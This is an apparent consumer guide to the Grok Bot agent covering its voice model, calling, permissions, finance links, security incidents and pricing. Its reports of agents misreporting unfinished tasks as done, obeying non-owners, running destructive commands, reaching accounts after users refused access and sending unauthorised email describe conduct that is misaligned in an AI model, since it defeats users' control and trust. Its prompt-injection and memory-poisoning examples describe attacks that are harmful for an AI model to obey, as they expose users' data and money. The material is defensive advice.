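The extra speed probably comes at least partly from Grok Voice 3.0, the speech model released on 14 October. Riley (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index*, reported that Grok Bot's voice mode runs on the new model. 杨 (2026), in *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0*, reported the same in a summary of the company's announcement.

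Grok Voice is a speech-to-speech model. Many older voice assistants use one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third program to read the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech model does all of this itself. Agora's *xAI Grok* describes a calling platform that switches off the three separate programs when a developer connects Grok's voice model to it.

A single model has fewer handoffs, which shortens the pause before each answer. It can also pick up on tone of voice, which is lost in a written transcript. LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* gives a response time of under 700 milliseconds for an earlier Grok voice model, so the new model's advertised time of "under one second" doesn't prove that it is faster.

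### How Grok Voice 3.0 scored

Most of the scores below come from SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), which cites tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. The Tau-Voice scores are from Riley's article.

| Test | What it measures | Grok Voice 3.0 | Grok Voice 2.0 | OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 | Google's Gemini 3.8 Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-Speech Index | Overall score from several tests | 86.9 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
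| Big Bench Audio | Reasoning about spoken questions | 98.5% | 97.2% | 90.1% | 97.7% |
| Speech Agent Arena | Which model people prefer in blind comparisons (a rating, not a percentage) | 1070 | 1011 | 1048 | 990 |
| Task success rate | Whether the model completes the caller's task | 94.8% | 94.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Full Duplex Bench | Handling of pauses, turn-taking and interruptions | 97.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 91.9% |
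| Tau-Voice | Support calls with strong accents and background noise | 71.6% | Not given | 74.5% | Not given |

Grok Voice 3.0 leads on every test except Tau-Voice. It completes tasks at almost the same rate as version 2.0, but people like it more. Its rating is 59 points higher, which means that people would choose it over version 2.0 about 58% of the time if the ratings follow the usual Elo formula.

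Tau-Voice is the most relevant test for someone calling from a street or a moving car, and it also has the lowest scores. On EVA-Bench, which the software company ServiceNow developed to test business calls, Grok Voice 3.0 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 74%. Even the best models still often make mistakes in difficult calls.

SpaceXSI also says the model starts speaking about 40% sooner than OpenAI's model on Tau-Voice. None of these figures measures how much faster Grok Bot's calls became between September and October. They also cover only the speech model. A Bot on a call may reply within a second that it will book a table, then take several minutes to do so on the restaurant's website.

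### When a Bot telephones a business

Musk previewed this feature on 25 October. By 4 November a user had described having a Bot phone a dental office about insurance, and two days later Hembree (2026) reported in *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* that Bots could make appointments and negotiate bills by phone. The feature therefore arrived shortly after the October releases. In the dentist example from the previous section, a US user could now ask the Bot to call the practice.

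The first time, the user has to accept calling terms, which allow calls only to US businesses and to people who have agreed to be called. Then, for each call:

1. The Bot shows whom it will call, and the user chooses "Call" or "Cancel".
2. A live transcript appears while the Bot talks.
3. If the other side asks something the Bot can't answer, the question appears on a card with a time limit, and the user types a reply or skips it.
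4. The user can end the call at any point, or join it with "Take over" when that button shows.
5. Afterwards, the user can read the transcript and play a recording.

It is best to stay near the phone or laptop during the call because of the time limit in step 3. A good request also specifies what the Bot may agree to: "Ask whether they have anything on Tuesday afternoon. Don't accept another day without asking me."

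The Bot must tell the person who answers that it is a virtual assistant, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*. It is unclear whether the Bot also mentions that the call is recorded. This matters because some US states require everyone on a call to consent to being recorded, and the user is responsible for following such laws.

Early calls came from temporary numbers. By 4 December, Bots could call from the user's own verified number, which a business is more likely to recognize and can call back. Using that number also ties the call more closely to the user. Hembree points out that the user is the caller of record, so anyone who sends a Bot to negotiate a phone bill should tell it beforehand not to agree to a new contract. Claiming afterwards that the Bot misunderstood may not help.

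### Starting by button, by Siri or from a car

Some iPhones have a programmable Action Button on the side. To use it for Grok Bot, the user opens Settings, chooses "Action Button", swipes to "Shortcut" and picks one of Grok Bot's shortcuts. "Start Voice Chat" begins a call. "Start Dictation" records a message that the user can send or cancel from the Lock Screen without opening the app, though xAI notes that the iPhone has to be unlocked. Both shortcuts also work through Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

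Dictation from the button works well for tasks a Bot can do in the cloud, such as "Find three hotels near the conference and send me the prices." It works less well for tasks that need the phone's own calendar or reminders, because a Bot can use those only while Grok Bot is open.

Tesla drivers can speak to Grok Bot through the car. EconoTimes' *Grok Bot Extends Mobile App Access to iOS and Android Users* named the Model Y and the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi, and gave ordering coffee and making reservations as examples. Tesla treats Grok Bot as separate from the standard Grok assistant, which can check a calendar or answer an email through its own connectors. A driver may therefore be using Grok when asking for the day's meetings and Grok Bot when asking for a dinner reservation.

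It is unclear how a driver approves a purchase or corrects a misheard order. It is safer to ask for options while driving ("Find a table for four near the office at seven") and confirm the booking once parked.

### Using X Chat

Users can message the same Bots they own in the Grok Bot app through X Chat, X's private messaging service, either in the X app or on the website. The feature was still rolling out in mid-November, so some subscribers whose plan includes it may not have it.

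To switch it on, the user updates the X app, opens X Chat and connects the Grok account to a Cursor account if asked. This works only for personal accounts. People whose Cursor account belongs to a team, or whose employer manages their email domain, have to use the Grok Bot app instead.

If a new Bot appears instead of the user's own, the X account is probably linked to a different Grok account, and trying again won't help. xAI gives steps for linking the right Grok account, but they fail if that account is already linked to another X account.

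Messaging a Bot in X Chat is different from letting it read conversations with other people. The October releases were widely described as giving Bots access to X messages, but xAI's guide covers only the user's conversations with Bots. It has no switch for opening other conversations to a Bot and no list of what the Bot could read or send in them. Nobody should subscribe for this ability without testing it first:

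1. Ask a friend to send a harmless message in X Chat, such as the name of a film.
2. Ask the Bot which film the friend mentioned.
3. If the Bot answers correctly, ask it to draft a reply and show the recipient, but not to send anything.

If the Bot can't find the message, the user can paste the text into the chat and ask for a reply to copy back. This takes a few seconds longer, but the Bot receives only what the user chose to share. Pasting is sensible even if the test succeeds, since other people's messages can contain instructions meant to mislead the Bot.

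### What happens to an encrypted conversation

X promotes X Chat as end-to-end encrypted, which is supposed to mean that only the people in a conversation can read it. Encryption protects a message on its way between them but doesn't control what the recipient does with it.

Suppose Ana tells Ben about an illness in X Chat, and Ben asks a Bot to help him reply. The Bot needs the readable text of Ana's message. If Ben pastes it in, the text goes to Cursor's servers and to an AI model, which may belong to another company. The encryption has worked as designed, but Ana's message is now in places she did not choose. If she later deletes it from X Chat, a copy may remain in Ben's chat with the Bot or in the Bot's memory.

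Direct access would have the same effect on a larger scale, because the Bot might read months of conversation to answer one question. Ana could not prevent this, however carefully she set up her own account.

She might not know about it either. Bots must introduce themselves on phone calls, but xAI's guide mentions no equivalent notice in X Chat, so it is safest to assume that the other person is not told. It is considerate to ask them before sharing a sensitive message with a Bot, and to tell them when a Bot wrote the reply.

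### Tagging the Bot in public

Tagging means mentioning @Bot, the product's account, in a post or reply on X. Users can easily confuse this with mentioning @Grok, the account of the company's chatbot, or with typing @ inside the Grok Bot app, which directs a message to one of the user's own Bots.

SpaceXSI lists X among the places where people can work with Bots, but its messaging guide has no instructions for public posts. It is therefore unclear whether a Bot tagged in one can use the person's connected accounts or remembers earlier work. The request is public, and the answer probably is too.

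Tagging is useful mainly when other people should see the result, such as a summary of a long public discussion for those taking part. Anyone who wants the summary only for themselves can paste a link to the discussion into a private chat.

### Choosing how to ask

| Method | A suitable task | A typical error | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call | Talking through the week's plans on a walk | The Bot hears "Jean" as "Gene" and looks up the wrong person | Spell the name and have the Bot repeat it |
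| Typed chat | Answering a supplier's email about an invoice | The reply goes to the wrong Alex | Give the full email address and check it in the draft |
| Tagging on X | Summarizing a public discussion for its participants | The request reveals something private | Write only what anyone may read |

Users can dictate a message in the app and correct the text before the Bot acts on it. This is safer than a call when a request includes an unusual name or an exact amount.

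Drafts are the best protection against messaging the wrong person. By default, a Bot prepares emails and Slack messages as drafts, and the user checks the recipients and text before choosing "Send". The option "Disable drafts for Bot" removes this step for that Bot, and Auto Review alone then determines whether the user is asked first. It is better to leave drafts on for any Bot that writes to customers or colleagues. Drafts don't appear in group chats, so it is also better to request these messages in the Bot's own chat.

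## Deciding how much access to give

Four questions help a user decide whether to connect an app or account:

1. What could the Bot read?
2. What could it change or send?
3. Could the user undo the change?
4. Who else would it affect?

*Apps and Connectors*, UT Austin's advice to its staff and students, includes the first two. The third often matters most. A user can retype a reminder that a Bot deletes, but can't take back an email once the wrong person has read it.

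If the Bot could do little harm and the user could undo it, the user can allow access. If a mistake would be permanent or affect other people, the Bot should ask first. If a single mistake could cause a greater loss than the user can bear, it is better to leave the account unconnected or open a separate one with less in it.

| App or account | Could read | Could change | Can the user undo it? | Who else it affects | A sensible start |
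|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | All reminders | Adds, edits, deletes | Usually | People who share a list | Allow |
| Contacts | Numbers, addresses, birthdays | Nothing | No, once the data has left the phone | Everyone in the address book | Share only some contacts |
| Gmail | The mailbox | Drafts, sends, labels | Not after sending | Everyone who writes to the user | Forward selected messages instead |
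| Smart locks | Whether doors are locked | Locks and unlocks | The lock, but not a break-in | The household | Leave off |
| Plaid (bank data) | Balances, spending, investments | Apparently nothing | No, if the data leaks | Joint account holders | Wait until there is a clear use |
| Robinhood (shares) | All the user's accounts there | Trades in one special account | No, if a trade loses money | Anyone relying on the money | A small balance |
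| Coinbase (cryptocurrency) | Depends on the permissions granted | Places trades | No, if a trade loses money | Anyone relying on the money | A small balance |

### Email and locks

Many services send password-reset links and sign-in codes by email, so a Bot that can read a mailbox may also be able to get into the user's accounts on those services. According to Cursor's *Connect apps*, every Bot on the account can use a connected mailbox.

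Users can give a Bot its own email address and forward only the messages it needs, such as invoices, without giving it access to the rest of the mailbox. This is also safer for outgoing mail. According to SpaceXSI, when an incoming message or a routine prompts the Bot to write from its own address, the email stays a draft until the user presses "Send". Forwarded messages always wait for approval.

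The iPhone's Home permission includes locks. xAI applies the same rules to locks, garage doors and security systems as to other Home accessories, so someone who allows Home access so the Bot can dim the lights may also be letting it unlock the front door. Anyone who still wants the Bot to control the lights should keep Auto Review on and add an "Ask first" rule for unlocking doors, opening the garage and turning off the alarm.

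### Bank and trading accounts

Grok Bot's finance integration launched on 26 September 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) quotes the announcement, which invited users to link bank, card and investment accounts and have a Bot "help manage" them. The integration uses Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other firms' apps. According to The Paypers, US users can use the integration to ask about their spending, savings, investments and cash flow.

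These descriptions don't mention moving money, so the Plaid link is probably read-only. But a Bot can also use a bank's website through its browser, where it can do whatever the site lets the user do. Anyone who wants a Bot only to read their finances should keep the cloud computer signed out of the bank.

At Robinhood, a US brokerage, an agent can see all of a customer's accounts, including account numbers and order history, but can trade only in a dedicated "Agentic" account, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Someone with $50,000 at Robinhood could put $500 in that account. Bad trades would then cost at most $500, provided the agent does not borrow or use options that can lose more than the stake. The agent could still see the other $49,500. Robinhood holds the customer responsible for every trade, even when the customer has told the agent to trade without asking.

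Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, also lets outside agents connect and place trades, as Bankless reported. Grok drove about 60% of the trading by AI agents there in mid-September, according to *Grok Dominates Coinbase's AI Trading with a 60% Share* (Daodu, 2026). That figure doesn't show whether those users made money. Before connecting, users should check whether the permission also lets the agent send coins to someone else, because cryptocurrency payments are generally irreversible.

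FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, has warned that agents may act without approval or go beyond what the user intended. The Decoder reported that general-purpose agents also often lack the knowledge for complex financial tasks. Grok Bot is a general-purpose agent, so it makes sense for users to start by having it explain a portfolio while they do the trading themselves.

### Honest mistakes

In early October, Grok Bot showed a chief executive's bank balances and spending to colleagues in the company's Slack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traced the leak to the cloud computer that the executive's agents shared. Nobody had attacked the account. Agents that could reach the bank data also worked in Slack, where colleagues could read their messages.

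A separate finance Bot would not have solved this. When work needs its own computer and logins, Cursor recommends a separate Cursor user. For an individual, this probably means a second subscription, so it may be cheaper to give up either the bank link or Slack.

An agent can also be wrong about what it has done. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents in realistic settings, documents eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In several cases, they reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The researchers selected these cases to show what can go wrong, so the study doesn't measure how often such failures happen. But the cases are a good reason to check important results in the account itself instead of relying on the Bot's report.

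Refusing a request may not be enough either. קאהאן (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, reported Israeli research on Grok's security, including work on AI agents that tried to reach email and calendars after users had refused them access. It is unclear whether Grok Bot behaves this way. The safest way to keep a Bot out of an account is never to connect that account.

### Prompt injection

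Prompt injection is text in a message or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. It works because both the user's request and the material an AI model reads reach the model as text, and the model has to judge which of it to obey. For example, a user might ask a Bot to summarize their mail, and one email might contain a request to send the sender some documents. The Bot should report the request. If it sends the documents instead, the attacker gets them without needing any of the user's passwords.

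Other agents have had this problem. In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), computer scientist Yue Xiao said it was relatively easy to steal personal data this way from OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves. OpenClaw's creator replied that its security was unfinished and that most breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines.

Grok Bot labels outside content as untrusted before the model reads it. SpaceXSI acknowledges that its defenses "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk.

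Nobody seems to have published a success rate for such attacks on Grok Bot. The nearest comparison is Anthropic's tests of its own browser agent. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, including an email telling the agent to delete the user's messages. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, the company reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against a simulated attacker that kept adapting its attempts.

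A company ran these tests on its own product, and the two sets had different designs. The results also don't carry over to Grok Bot, which has different safeguards and may use different models. But they suggest that defenses can improve a lot without stopping every attack. Even a 1% success rate is worth an attacker's time, because if 10,000 people's agents read the same malicious email and 1% follow its instructions, the attacker has 100 victims.

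### Why some kinds of access are riskier together

The worst outcomes are possible only when the bot can read private data, receive messages from outsiders and send messages itself. According to Captain Compliance, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, warns about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and the power to act. The table shows why removing any one of the three helps.

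| What the Bot has | What a malicious message could do |
|---|---|
| Private data and outside messages, but no way to send | Distort a summary, but not get the data out |
| Private data and a way to send, but no outside messages | Nothing, because it never reaches the Bot |
| Outside messages and a way to send, but no private data | Make the Bot send junk, but not secrets |
| All three | Make the Bot send private data to the attacker |

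The Gmail connector supplies all three by itself. Keeping drafts on makes it harder to send data out by email, but a Bot can also send it out by posting in Slack or filling in a web form. Someone who wants a Bot to read mail from strangers should therefore keep bank data and confidential files off that Grok Bot account. The same applies if the Bot reads other people's messages in X Chat.

### What approvals and Auto Review miss

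Besides misjudging some actions, Auto Review never checks others. SpaceXSI gives changes to a Bot's memory and most settings as examples.

The gap in memory could cause harm weeks later. If a false email gets a Bot to remember new bank details for the printer, the Bot may use them when the user next asks it to pay one of the printer's invoices. Auto Review might not flag the payment, because it would match the user's request. Users whose Bots handle payments can check for this by occasionally asking what the Bot remembers about each supplier, and by comparing the bank details on the approval card with those on an older invoice.

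Approvals also work only if the user reads them. Someone who sees dozens of cards a day may start pressing "Always allow", which saves a rule that lets similar actions run without approval. It is worth checking the saved rules every month or so and deleting any that are too broad. Cards with a warning, such as "This can't be undone" or "This shares your data outside this chat", deserve the most attention.

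### Letting a Bot use the user's own computer

The desktop app can also let a Bot run commands and read files on the user's own Mac or Windows computer. By default, the app asks every time and shows the exact command. If the user presses "Always allow" on the first request, the permission covers every Bot.

Blake said Auto Review checks tasks before the Bot runs them on the user's computer. But SpaceXSI says Auto Review governs work on the cloud computer, and it treats running tasks on the user's computer as separate. Until the company clears this up, users should assume that their own approval is the only check on the Bot's access to their files.

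The card does little to protect someone who can't understand the command on it. SpaceXSI recommends "Never allow" unless the user has a specific reason to let a Bot use local files. If a Bot needs one spreadsheet, the user can attach it to the chat.

### Passwords and payment cards

1Password's new integration for agents lets a Bot sign in without seeing the password. When the Bot needs a login, the user opens 1Password, chooses which login to share and approves the request. 1Password then fills in the login. The integration was still rolling out when Cursor described it. It doesn't fill payment cards, and it offers only logins from the user's personal vault, not shared ones.

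This protects the password but not the account, because the Bot can do whatever the website allows once it is signed in. A login the user has shared also stays available in later chats, so approving it for one task may let the Bot use it for others.

Payment cards have less protection than passwords, and SpaceXSI's pages are inconsistent about whether a Bot can see them. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, updated on 12 November, says the model doesn't see cards saved in Vault. But SpaceXSI wrote on 23 November that, in the app's chats, a Bot can see a saved card's number and security code so that it can type them at checkout. The later page is more specific and probably right, which is another reason not to save a card. Someone who wants a Bot to shop regularly could still save one with a low spending limit.

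### Controls for employers

SpaceXSI opened Grok Bot to large companies on 3 September with new controls over access, networks and record-keeping. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) called the product "secure by default" because a Bot starts with no access. But the defaults are looser once an employee has signed a Bot in to something, as Cursor's and SpaceXSI's manuals show:

| Control | Default |
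|---|---|
| Limits on which websites Bots can reach | All sites allowed |
| Preventing employees from turning off Auto Review | Off |
| Recording what Bots do | Off |
| Running commands with full administrator rights on the cloud computer | Allowed |
| Using an employee's own computer | Each employee decides |

Only Enterprise customers can change the first four settings. Smaller companies on the Teams plan generally get Grok Bot automatically and have no switch to turn it off.

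Blocking a connector doesn't block the service's website, so a Bot barred from connecting to Google Drive may still open it in the browser. In the modes that allow only approved sites, the website limits don't cover connectors unless the administrator also turns on "Apply to MCP servers" (MCP is the standard that many connectors use).

Cursor also records only part of what a Bot does. It keeps details such as which page a Bot visited and which approval let an action run, but no screenshots, clicks or typed text. An investigator could see that a Bot had opened the payroll site but not what it had typed there. Cursor keeps these records for 90 days, so a firm that needs them for longer has to export them.

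### What the company stores, trains on and deletes

The rules below come from documentation that SpaceXSI updated on 23 November and from Cursor's administrator manual. The binding terms are in Cursor's Privacy Policy and contracts, which anyone connecting confidential data should read first.

Grok Bot requires the company to store data. It doesn't work with Cursor's strictest older setting, Legacy Privacy Mode. The cloud computer is in the United States, and its files and browser sessions remain on disk when it is idle.

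The current Privacy Mode, a setting in the Cursor account, prevents SpaceXSI from training on a customer's data. When it is on, outside model providers don't keep prompts or answers either, though they may store material their safety systems flag. Users should check the setting before connecting anything, and if it is off, they should assume that SpaceXSI may train on their data.

Deletion is more complicated. Business customers have a contract under which the company deletes or returns data within 30 days of a written request after the service ends. For individuals, the manual refers to Cursor's terms and gives no deadline. Deleting a Bot leaves its files and browser sessions on the cloud computer. To remove access properly, a user should:

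1. Pause or delete the routines that use the account.
2. Sign out of the website on the cloud computer.
3. Uninstall the connector and revoke its permission in the outside service.
4. Delete the files the Bot saved, and ask it to forget what it remembers.

Disconnecting an account may not delete what an agent has already copied. Early testers of Instinct, a rival agent, found it had kept and summarized emails after they revoked its access, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*. One tester's agent also sent an email without permission. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) classed the case as a hazard because there was no confirmed harm. Grok Bot may handle this better, but its chats and memory can also retain summaries.

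### The company's record

Some people would not give Musk's company their data whatever the settings, and the way it has run its other Grok products gives them some reason to object.

The incident most relevant to Grok Bot involved Grok Build, the company's coding tool. In July 2026, a researcher found it was uploading developers' entire code repositories to company-controlled storage. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) said the uploads seemed to go far beyond what the tool needed and might include passwords. The tool uploaded repositories even after users told it not to open certain files, according to OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026). The company disabled the feature and promised to delete the data.

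In November, researchers found 35,578 apps built with Grok that anyone could open without signing in. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reported that the apps exposed internal data from X, SpaceXSI and 30 other organizations. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) reported that the apps later went offline. The people who built the apps may share the blame, but if the company's own data leaked, ordinary users can hardly expect to avoid such mistakes every time.

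In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quoted a researcher who had reported prompt injection flaws to xAI in 2024. The company closed every report as "Informational". In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok users' shared chats had been found in Google's search results. Musk had earlier promoted Grok when the same thing happened to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Others object to what Grok has said in the past, which privacy settings can't address. In July 2025, the chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a faulty code update, which it removed. Tsai's *Grok Bot* (2026), a blog post by a Mac developer, quotes a technologist who had heard good things about Grok Bot from people he respected but would not use it "as a point of principle" because of that episode.

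In response to security concerns, SpaceXSI says that each user's cloud computer is isolated, that Bots start without access and that users approve sensitive actions. Cursor's parent company also holds two international certifications that cover Grok Bot, one for information security and one for managing AI. These are real safeguards, and the company is now much more open about prompt injection than the 2024 complaint suggests. But a certification assesses how a company manages risk and doesn't guarantee that a product will never leak.

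### The case for broad access, and the case for withholding it

An agent is useful largely because it can work across several accounts. SpaceXSI's examples include a recruiting Bot that finds candidates overnight and fills in scorecards from recorded interviews, and a purchasing Bot that found tens of thousands of dollars in savings by watching spending, usage and renewals together. Both jobs require more than one account. A user who has to copy every message into the chat still does much of the work. A human assistant would also need access to the mail and calendar.

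Supporters can also argue that too many approval requests make people careless. Someone who approves three important actions a day may check them more carefully than someone who approves fifty trivial ones. Broad access with a few strict rules could then be safer than narrow access with constant interruptions.

People who withhold access point out that the user does not bear all the risk. Like Ana in the X Chat example, people who email the user never agreed to share their secrets with an agent. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that AI firms and the data their tools collect could become targets for exploitation. Some early users of personal agents have deleted them over privacy worries, according to a Business Insider report cited by Constantin. One person in that report kept using Grok Bot but had not connected it to his email.

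That user's compromise is a good default. Most of the evidence for large benefits comes from the company selling the product, and the Slack leak shows that a serious mistake can happen without an attacker. But most of the other incidents involved different products, so they don't justify avoiding Grok Bot for low-risk work such as research on public websites.

Before connecting a mailbox, a user can test the benefit by forwarding one kind of message, such as invoices, to the Bot's own address for two weeks. If this saves only a few minutes, full access is probably not worth the risk. If it saves hours, the user could then connect a second Gmail account that receives only bills and receipts, with drafts left on.

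## What it costs and how long the allowance lasts

Grok Bot has no subscription of its own. New customers get it with The X Subscription, which also covers the Grok chatbot, Cursor's coding tools and extra features on X. The monthly prices below come from xAI's *Pricing* as of 25 November. *Grok Pricing 2026* (Leviim, 2026) recorded the annual prices a month earlier.

| Plan | Monthly price | Annual price | Weekly allowance | Grok Bot |
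|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | None | Limited | No |
| Plus | $8 | $80 | Base amount | No |
| Premium | $30 | $300 | 4 times Plus | Yes |
| Super | $100 | $1,000 | 15 times Plus | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | $2,000 | 50 times Plus | Yes |

Team seats cost the same as individual plans, and large companies negotiate their own terms. According to Copes, Bots can join meetings only on Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, and only Team and Enterprise customers can create a Team Bot.

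SpaceXSI doesn't publish how much work the Plus allowance covers, so customers can't convert "4 times Plus" into a number of tasks. They can still compare the plans by usage per dollar, and Ultra is the best value. It gives 12.5 times as much usage as Premium for less than seven times the price, or nearly twice as much per dollar. Super gives only about an eighth more per dollar than Premium.

Grok, Grok Bot and Cursor share one weekly allowance, so making videos in Grok on Monday leaves less for Bots on Friday.

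People who already had a SuperGrok, Cursor or X Premium+ plan can keep it. On these older plans, Grok Bot has its own weekly allowance. If someone pays for two of them, Grok Bot uses the larger allowance rather than the total. Switching to The X Subscription is permanent, and its effect is hard to predict without knowing the size of the new pool. Switching may suit people who use Bots heavily and little else. One SuperGrok Heavy subscriber, paying $300 a month, had used 70% of the Grok Bot allowance in two and a half days but only 6% of the separate Grok allowance.

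### How access widened

At the launch on 11 August, Grok Bot came only with SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* put the lowest price at $120 a month.

The minimum price then fell quickly. On 21 August, the company added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and Cursor Teams Standard to the plans with access listed in its documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). Five days later, Tech Dev Notes reported that access had been extended to the $30 SuperGrok plan, and the company's Grok Bot page listed Cursor Pro at $20. Large companies got access on 3 September.

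The X Subscription replaced these plans for new customers on 12 October. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) confirms the reported prices of $30, $100 and $200. The lowest price for access therefore rose from $20 to $30, although Premium includes benefits that SpaceXSI says used to cost a combined $90 a month.

### Why an agent costs more to serve than a chatbot

AI companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A chatbot typically answers a question with one call to a model, while an agent works in steps and makes many calls, each of which includes a longer record of the work so far.

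The table compares a chatbot's answer with two agent jobs. The token counts are illustrative, not measurements of Grok Bot. Each job's record starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step, 200 of which the model writes.

| | Chatbot answer | Agent job, 20 steps | Agent job, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Tokens read | 1,000 | 480,000 | 1,760,000 |
| Tokens written | 500 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
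| Cost at developer prices | $0.005 | $0.33 | $1.05 |

In the longer job, the first call reads 5,000 tokens and the fortieth reads 83,000. The costs are based on the developer prices that Leviim lists for Grok 4.7, which are $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. Cached tokens, which the system has kept from an earlier call, cost $0.50 per million. Even with this discount, the 40-step job costs about 200 times as much as the chatbot's answer. It also costs more than three times as much as the 20-step job, because the later calls reread more tokens.

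A job costs more in a long conversation because every call also rereads the existing conversation. Starting the 40-step job in a chat that already held 100,000 tokens would raise its cost from $1.05 to about $3.20.

Real usage can be far higher. In olegdater's *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a subscriber to a $200-a-month plan reported using about 284 million tokens in two days, 84% of them cached. At the same developer prices, those tokens would cost at least $210. The subscriber used 65% of the week's allowance on the first day and 99% by the end of the third.

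The gap between a plan's price and the value of its usage may have been even wider on cheaper plans. In August, $69.94 of Grok Bot usage took up 35% of a Cursor Pro user's weekly allowance, according to the forum thread *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?* This implies about $200 of usage a week on a plan that costs $20 a month. These figures are based on developer prices rather than the company's own costs, and many subscribers don't use their full allowance. Even so, a company that gives away this much usage has a strong reason to reduce it.

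### The November limits

Over the Halloween weekend, subscribers began to use up their weekly allowance early. *Musk bremst Grok Bot* (Schock, 2026) relayed reports that weekly meters had jumped from about 50% to 100% while the Bots were idle. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) described one user whose meter went from 56% to 100% in an hour and another who said the company had halved the limit.

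On 1 November, a subscriber whose allowance had run out four days early asked Musk for a reset. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". He did not give the new limits, and it is unclear which plans' allowances the company cut. When another user complained, Musk asked whether upgrading would be too expensive.

A halved allowance would explain the sudden jumps, because someone who had used half of the old allowance would have used all of the new one without giving a Bot any more work. Other subscribers reported much larger cuts. One said a $200 plan that used to last seven days now lasted 14 hours, a twelvefold drop. This is weak evidence of how much the allowance shrank, because nobody has verified it and the subscriber's Bots were not doing the same work in both periods.

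The price list showed the same prices and multiples on 25 November as on 12 October, with no sign of a cut. It defines each paid allowance as a multiple of the Plus allowance, so SpaceXSI can reduce all of them by reducing that one, without changing the page. This is a good reason to pay monthly. An annual plan saves two months' payments, but the buyer can't know how much usage it will include by spring, and the company generally doesn't give refunds unless the law requires them.

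On 31 August, before the limits tightened, Musk said automatic token optimization was coming "soon", according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Is Getting Cheaper* (2026). SpaceXSI says version 1.0 needs fewer resources, but doesn't say how many fewer. If the allowance was halved, Bots would have to use half as much for each task for users to get as much done as before.

SpaceXSI does not seem to have announced a return to the old limits. Subscribers can earn a usage reset by inviting a friend to Grok Bot, according to Cursor's *Plans and billing*, but this doesn't help them plan a normal week.

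The pressure on allowances may last even if Bots become more efficient, because SpaceX can rent its computers to others. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Google lease capacity from the company and that customers are renewing such contracts at higher prices. Musk aims to split the capacity evenly between SpaceX's own AI products and outside customers. He also said that Grok Bot might eventually use most of it, which suggests he would rather expand the product than ration it.

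### Muse and Dots

Meta's personal agent, Muse, is also costly to run, as Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October. Meta expects to make its computing ten times as efficient within a year.

OpenAI, which makes the Dots agents, also sells subscriptions that can cost it far more than they bring in. TechSpot cited a June estimate that someone who fully used a $200 ChatGPT Pro plan could run up $14,000 in usage at developer prices. The estimate does not cover Dots.

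Users who leave Grok Bot because of its limits may face similar limits elsewhere. ChatGPT users were complaining about new limits at about the same time, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'*. Wikitree, a Korean news site, reported that other AI companies changed how they count usage the same week.

The price of a correct result on the same few tasks is a better way to compare the three products than the subscription price, which doesn't show how much work each plan covers. If a typical task uses 2% of the weekly allowance on Premium, the plan covers about 217 tasks a month, at 14 cents each. If half of them fail, each correct result costs 28 cents.

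### Avoiding extra charges

When the weekly allowance runs out, Bots stop until it resets, unless the user has arranged to pay for more. This can interrupt a routine the user depends on, such as paying invoices on time.

On The X Subscription, extra usage comes from prepaid credit. Leaving "Auto Top-up" off prevents users from buying more by accident. Credit is for emergencies, since it costs more per action than usage within the plan, as xAI explained in July and Leviim confirmed for the new plans.

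Older Cursor plans carry a greater risk of a surprise bill. If on-demand usage is on, as it is by default on older Teams plans, Grok Bot moves from the allowance to paid usage without warning. A reply in the forum thread *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand* said this was intended and recommended a spending limit of $0 to prevent it. With a higher limit, a Bot can still go over by finishing a job it has already started.

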